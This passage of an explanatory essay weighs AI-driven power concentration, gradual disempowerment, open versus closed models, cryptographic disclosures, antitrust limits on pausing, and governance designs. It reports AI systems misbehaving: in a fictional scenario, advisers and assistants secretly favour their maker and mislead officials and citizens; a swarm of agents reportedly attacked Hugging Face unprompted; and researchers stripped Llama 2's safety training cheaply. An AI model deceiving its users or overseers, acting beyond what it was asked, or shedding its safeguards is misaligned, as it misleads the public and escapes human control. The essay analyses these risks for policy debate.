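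A model from Princeton University offers some support for both explanations. In the model, regions that began extraction with more human and social capital, such as education and trust, were much more likely to avoid the curse. But a shock such as a fall in commodity prices could push even a varied economy into dependence on one resource, which it might struggle to escape. The model concerns economic development and institutions in general, so it offers little evidence about elections.

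Undemocratic rentier states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine cite, argue that autocrats share oil wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt.

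Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones. If they are right, people would lose the protection that worked in Oman and have to rely on the one that worked in Norway.

### How the pressures could combine

Economic loss alone might not be enough to concentrate power. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar argues that it is much more dangerous when combined with power grabs and damage to people's ability to understand what is happening. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier. Someone who has taken over a company or ministry can use it to gain more wealth and control what others know. A confused public is less able to stop people from seizing power or accumulating wealth in this way.

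Hadshar illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI. In the scenario, AI companies pay most of America's federal taxes by 2032, and Apex supplies the AI advisers to the council that oversees the technology. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to collapse and to China overtaking the United States. The president drops the idea. Apex and its rival also made the AI assistants that citizens use, so citizens who ask their assistants about the merger are told that it serves the national interest.

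No one in this story has to send troops to the White House, although the AI systems do secretly favour Apex. Public understanding might also deteriorate without any deliberate bias, because change becomes too fast for people to follow or because companies keep their best systems secret for good security reasons.

Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, so they have a strong reason to cooperate against it if they see it coming. But AI could also damage public understanding, which 80,000 Hours calls the least studied of these dangers. It isn't clear, for example, how well AI could manipulate legislators, and it could also help voters check what companies and politicians tell them.

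### Votes without wages

People who lost their wages would still have their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, raises this objection to fears of gradual disempowerment, arguing that the representatives people elect can regulate AI. Retired people show how much a vote can be worth. They do little paid work, but few politicians in a democracy dare to cut their pensions.

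*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) replies that people could keep their voting rights and formal authority while the real decisions moved elsewhere. Each time officials let AI decide for them, they would lose some of the expertise they need to question it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections, but where a few rich people settle foreign policy and decide what the country invests in. The parties use biased AI from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, who compete over the size of government payments.

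Pensioners show that people can have political power without economic value. But their votes matter because officials count them honestly and soldiers and civil servants obey whoever wins. If AI took over those jobs, votes would matter only to the extent that the AI obeyed the law. The objection is therefore strong for a country that automates its factories and offices, but much weaker for one that also automates its army and civil service.

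Voters might also act long before they lost their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in politics will organise, and the resulting conflict could slow the spread of AI, redirect it or reverse it. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) likewise argues that people who worry about the far future underestimate how well ordinary liberal institutions can steer a society away from disaster.

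This is a gap in the argument, but opposition doesn't always succeed. In 1811 and 1812 English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of troops, and the machines spread anyway. Unlike the Luddites, workers today can vote, and they can also strike for as long as employers need them. Their opposition would be much more likely to succeed early in the process than late.

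### Taxing the machines

A state could also tax capital and use the revenue to support everyone. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models read and write. It argues that governments should pass such taxes soon, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper exaggerates poverty in rentier states, saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on that claim.

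An early law would help only if later governments kept it. A government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the tax or spend the money on something else. Giving people shares in AI companies might last longer than yearly payments, because to undo it a government would have to take property from millions of owners. The government would also have to keep collecting tax from those owners, which would give it some reason to consider their interests.

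Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the gains but sees two weaknesses. Rich countries give very little to poor ones today, so they might not share these gains abroad. People who live on state payments also lack the bargaining power that workers get from being able to strike. Taxing capital could therefore prevent poverty, at least in countries with AI companies to tax, but it would not replace that bargaining power.

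### Could people reverse it?

Even a very unequal distribution of power might not be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours considers the possibility that the people in charge would let everyone else become far richer than today's rich. Rulers with nothing to fear would also have less reason to jail their critics. Hadshar doesn't find these points very convincing, because nothing would oblige such rulers to stay generous.

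Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that each step towards a permanent loss of power needs its own evidence. A society could hand many decisions to AI and still keep the right to take them back, alternatives to the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. A hospital can switch off a faulty AI system if its doctors still practise diagnosis, but it would find this much harder if it had dismissed those doctors ten years earlier, even if it still had the legal right to switch the system off.

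*Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that distributions of power could become locked in, along with values and institutions. The paper disputes Bostrom's view that people who care about the long-term future should focus overwhelmingly on preventing existential catastrophe. It argues that this focus makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. If many futures lie in between, it matters a great deal who holds power when lock-in happens. A future in which a few families own nearly everything might avoid extinction and still be much worse than one in which people share power.

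Past regimes have rarely lasted more than a few centuries. Rulers die, their successors change course, and subjects or foreign enemies overthrow them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how advanced AI could remove the first two problems. A regime could give AI systems its founders' values, store exact copies of those systems in many places, and use them to correct any later drift. 80,000 Hours adds that strikes and uprisings would achieve little once machines did the work and the fighting, and that a regime ruling the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

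Each of these mechanisms depends on technology that nobody has yet built, and the last also requires a world government. While several states remain independent, a rival can still offer dissidents refuge or show that another system works better. Gradual disempowerment could therefore advance far in one country without becoming permanent, unless other countries were changing in the same direction.

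### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks from AI. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk in a field they knew, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

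On average, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 at 18.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8), assuming that companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The average fell to 11 per cent when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They had to imagine the measures for themselves, so the drop doesn't show which policies would help.

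The 18 per cent figure covers more than extreme power concentration, because the study's definition of the risk also included an unfair distribution of benefits. Its examples of catastrophe included more than a million deaths and the worldwide collapse of democracy, but also a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, less than a thousandth of yearly world output. An authoritarian takeover that was neither global nor locked in counted only as "severe", one level lower. The experts may therefore have had very different outcomes in mind, such as a market crash or a permanent dictatorship.

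The estimate also comes from only 80 of the 272 experts, those who named power centralisation as one of their fields. The confidence interval indicates how much the average might vary between similar panels, and the true probability could easily lie outside it. The average also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. It would still have been 18 per cent if 20 of them had answered 60 per cent and the other 60 had answered 4 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts did disagree sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and that power centralisation was among the harder risks to judge because nothing like it has happened before.

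The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Five years is also short for a gradual process, so the study may miss much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

The survey is better evidence of what these specialists consider important. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 per cent chose power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

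## Is AI safer in few hands or in many?

Protecting people from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks can conflict with preventing the centralisation of power. Keeping the strongest AI from most people makes it harder for criminals and terrorists to misuse it, but also gives more power to the few who have it.

### The case for few hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept those materials from everyone, and in any large population a few people would have set off a bomb. In reality a bomb takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, but nobody could have known that before doing the physics.

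Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop small groups before they act, no authority can make states cooperate, and people have very different motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's people or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

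The more people hold a dangerous technology, the more likely it is that at least one of them will try to cause a catastrophe. If each holder has a one in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 0.01 per cent with ten holders and 63 per cent with 100,000.

AI could bring the world closer to this condition by giving individuals expert help with making a pathogen or carrying out a cyberattack. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse such requests, but it has much less control over a model that people can download. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

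Having fewer developers could also make AI safer by giving governments fewer companies to protect from spies and putting less pressure on each developer to neglect safety in order to beat a rival. Each additional developer also raises the chance that someone will build AI that escapes human control. If three developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 14 per cent.

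The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable, because he has seen no data series in which small groups do more and more damage. He also worries that rules designed for extreme but very unlikely cases will be bad rules. His post predates today's AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. This forecast does not provide the data on increasing damage that Hanson had asked for.

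Bostrom's remedy is also dangerous. He thinks a vulnerable world would need far stronger preventive policing and global governance, possibly including surveillance of nearly everyone, and an authority with those powers could abuse them. He also describes a world that would be unsafe even if only a few powerful states held the technology, because each could destroy its rivals by striking first.

### The case for many hands

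If only one organisation has the best AI, anyone who gains control of that organisation also controls the AI. Several independent groups with similar AI can expose or resist each other's abuses.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this case in *My techno-optimism* (2023). In nine online polls, he asked whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten more years for it. A majority chose the delay every time, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. People who answer Buterin's polls are not typical of the public, but the result shows how hard it is to name an institution that people would trust with a monopoly.

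Buterin wants inventors to concentrate on technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, air filters and more secure software. He doesn't want to spread every capability at once, but with better defences, a society could let more people have powerful tools at less risk.

Sam Altman of OpenAI also worries about control by a few. He said in an interview that people who fear losing control of AI may be too willing to trade liberty for safety (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). OpenAI nevertheless keeps its strongest models closed. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to release open-weight models, though Wheatley reports that one reason is commercial, since the developers could otherwise lose customers to Chinese competitors.

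Open weights let more people look for faults in a model. Auditors can examine its internal workings instead of only asking it questions, though they usually still lack its training data. Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can run a model on its own computers to check its software for security flaws, and no company or foreign government can cut off its access.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that an open model should be judged only by the danger it adds beyond that of tools people already have, such as search engines and closed models. They found too little research to measure this added danger for most kinds of misuse. The lack of research is a fair objection to confident warnings, but it isn't evidence that the added danger is small, especially now that models are much better at hacking.

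### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Suppose a program has 100 security flaws. Attackers find each flaw with probability *a* and defenders find it with probability *d*. If defenders fix everything they find in time, the expected number of flaws that attackers can use is

100 × a × (1 − d).

| Chance that attackers find a flaw | Chance that defenders find it | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
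| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 50% | 90% | 5 |

When attackers and defenders get the same tools, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern described in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019). Giving defenders access first is meant to provide them with better tools than the attackers have, as in the last row of the table.

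The formula holds only if defenders can fix what they find. Software companies can often release a fix within days, but nobody can do the same for the human body. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe therefore warn against copying the habits of computer security in other fields. A published method for making a virus more dangerous could help attackers for years before anyone had a vaccine.

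The answer also depends on how far people can trust whoever controls the technology. Their intentions are hard to verify and may change, so it is safer to ask whether anyone could stop them from abusing their position.

| | Defence gains more | Attack gains more |
|---|---|---|
| **Courts, voters or rivals can stop the controllers** | Share widely, mainly because more people benefit | Few hands are safer |
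| **Nobody can stop the controllers** | Many hands are safer | Neither is safe, so slow the technology down or build better checks first |

The same AI model may help defenders more in software but attackers more in biology, so where possible it would be better to restrict particular abilities than whole models.

### The weaknesses that two companies kept secret

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to reveal. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods, and the statement doesn't name the affected algorithms.

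According to the statement, the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public. They also don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack threatened any system in use, so publishing them helped researchers without exposing anyone.

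The December findings seem to fit the top right of the table for now. Attackers could use a published method at once, whereas many organisations would need years to replace their cryptography. If a weakness allowed decryption, replacing the cryptography would not protect messages that attackers had already recorded.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of such findings but opposes slowing the research. Cryptography became strong because researchers kept trying to break it in public, and Goldwasser, a cryptographer, doubts that a few laboratories or one country could keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. Two companies' independent discovery of weaknesses and GCHQ's short-lived secret lead in public-key cryptography both support her view. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she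 has a commercial interest in the subject.

There may also be no better time to find such weaknesses, as the cryptographer Matthew Green said after the July findings (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world is already choosing and installing new algorithms, so researchers can still reject a bad one. This would help little if AI broke the replacements too. On 30 November Anthropic published a new attack on some lattice-based schemes, a family that includes leading post-quantum methods, but Goldwasser writes that threatening systems in use would take astronomical quantum computing resources.

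Secrecy gives the US government an advantage. Its National Security Agency protects American systems but also intercepts foreign communications, so it could have a reason to use the weaknesses against countries that were slow to switch. There is no public evidence that it has done so. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the companies have judged the danger correctly.

A publication deadline would reduce both problems. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Replacing cryptography takes much longer, but the companies could still set a date or let independent cryptographers review the findings in confidence.

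### An agreement to slow down

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that frontier developers slow down together (Amodei, 2026). His main reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

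Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to allow this whatever its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort of this kind, according to The AI Daily Brief.

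An agreement between the companies might be illegal, because American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without considering the reasons for it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that a joint pause could count as such a deal. A pause needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties to work, and these would also be evidence of an illegal agreement.

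Even if a court did consider the companies' reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding for their work would endanger the public. Companies that lost could have to pay three times the damages they caused.

Felstead compares several ways to arrange pauses. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but so is the effect. A formal agreement between companies carries the greatest legal risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, would be easier to defend. The simplest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at defined levels of danger, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead doesn't expect Congress to act soon.

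The companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law met strong opposition. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that new regulations would protect the leading companies from competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" if those companies also wanted an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a Washington Monthly article, dismisses the request as "a ruse". A lawsuit alleges that four developers had already coordinated a slowdown (AP, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But some senators tried to add an AI exemption to the yearly defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

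The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies don't need to collude to share safety information. She says that letting them collude could allow them to form a cartel and escape the pressure that lawsuits put on makers of dangerous products. She wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to enforce the law too, so that companies can't avoid it by capturing one federal agency. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, although many wanted regulators to explain what kinds of cooperation they would allow.

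Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Limiting the pace of development for every company could preserve their ranking. But it would also narrow the gap in capability between them, because a lead of a few months is a smaller advantage when progress is slower. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, smaller developers could catch up.

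Expensive rules would burden small developers more than large ones. If compliance cost every developer 50 million dollars a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that brings in 50 billion, but half the revenue of one that brings in 100 million. Critics' warning that regulation protects the leading companies is therefore most convincing when those companies write the rules and everyone has to meet them, and less convincing when a public law limits only the strongest models.

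Amodei has since moved closer to that approach. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### One project, several or an international body

Some proposals would go further by changing who builds the most advanced AI. They mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

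| Design | Who could abuse it | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| One national project | The head of government or the project's leaders | Legislators and courts, if they can inspect it |
| Several competing developers | A developer far ahead of the rest, or the government that has authority over them | Rival developers, regulators and courts |
| An international body | The country that hosts the computers, or a bloc with enough votes | Other members, if they control something the project needs |

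In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson find it very unclear whether merging Western developers would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be harmful, because it would concentrate power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies and might make it easier to keep secrets. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict, because, as Hadshar and Davidson explain, a larger American lead could let the United States slow down or could frighten China into going faster. A single project would also give its leaders the exclusive access that makes a coup easier, and no rival company would be in a position to notice.

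Several competing developers provide some of the checks that a single project lacks. But they also race each other, and the American ones are all subject to one government, which showed in June that it could force a company to withdraw its models. Open-weight developers and companies in other countries make this arrangement more robust, but they also make it harder for developers to slow down together.

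The precedent for an international body is Intelsat, which the United States and several other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, began with 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's voting share at 40 per cent. Countries joined because they wanted telephone and television links.

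Researchers at Forethought have considered an "Intelsat model" for AGI, in which a US-led coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications.

Unlike the Baruch Plan, this design could begin among allies without a rival's consent. But a rival outside it may build its own system. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. China might respond to a Western coalition in the same way, and the race would continue between two larger groups.

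Voting rules would also protect members less in an AGI project than they did in Intelsat. No member of Intelsat could use a telephone satellite to overthrow the others. If all the AGI project's computers were in the United States, a president could seize them and ignore the vote. The members could reduce this danger by placing data centres in several countries, or by encrypting the model's weights and dividing the key so that no country could use the model alone. Members that supply essential equipment, such as the Netherlands, would also have some leverage.

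Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion that follows is large enough. The project's voting rules would then matter as much as a constitution, so its members would have to agree on them before the project succeeded.

### Sharing the use of a model without its weights

A developer can guard a model's weights and still let millions of people use it. This spreads many of the benefits while letting the developer refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But control stays centralised, so the developer can raise prices or drop a customer, and a government can order the developer to cut off a whole country.

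Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes the writer Alex Chalmers, who would divide responsibility by subject. States would handle the security of frontier weights and set limits on the most dangerous capabilities. Professional bodies, universities and open-source communities would govern how people use AI in the fields they understand. A medical association, for example, might decide when doctors could rely on a model's diagnosis. Developers would have to satisfy many institutions instead of capturing one regulator. Chalmers concedes this would not change who builds the models.

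Another compromise is to give defenders the most dangerous abilities first. For example, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose attackers get a similar model three months after defenders do. If organisations repair half of their remaining vulnerable systems every month, an eighth will still be vulnerable by then. If they take six months to repair half, 71 per cent will still be vulnerable. A small water company with one computer technician may need money and staff more than early access to a model.

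Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. A developer will probably think of large software companies and its own government before a hospital in Kenya. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make the choice fairer and harder to abuse for political purposes.

### What would change the answer

Better defences would strengthen the case for wide access. If organisations could repair security flaws in their software within days, developers could release strong hacking tools with much less danger. In biology, much faster vaccine development and better protection against airborne disease would have the same effect. But evidence that ordinary people could use AI to make a pathogen would be a strong reason to restrict that ability, even if the people controlling it were not very trustworthy.

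Whether restrictions make AI safer also depends on how far ahead the leading developers are. While open-weight models are only a few months behind, a restriction mostly delays misuse, so it is worth having only if defenders use that time. If the leaders pulled years ahead, the same restriction would prevent misuse for longer, but it could also become much more dangerous because it would give them far more power over everyone else.

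If developers can't reliably control their own AI, it may be dangerous in anyone's hands. That would favour slowing down every frontier developer over releasing AI widely or rushing a single project. Having only a few developers would be safer if legislatures and courts had their own experts, access to the best models and the power to inspect those developers.

It is also easier to relax a restriction than to undo a release. Nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within three weeks. This is a good reason to start cautiously with a new and dangerous ability. But people who benefit from a restriction may want to keep it after the danger has passed, so each restriction should expire on a fixed date unless an independent body renews it.
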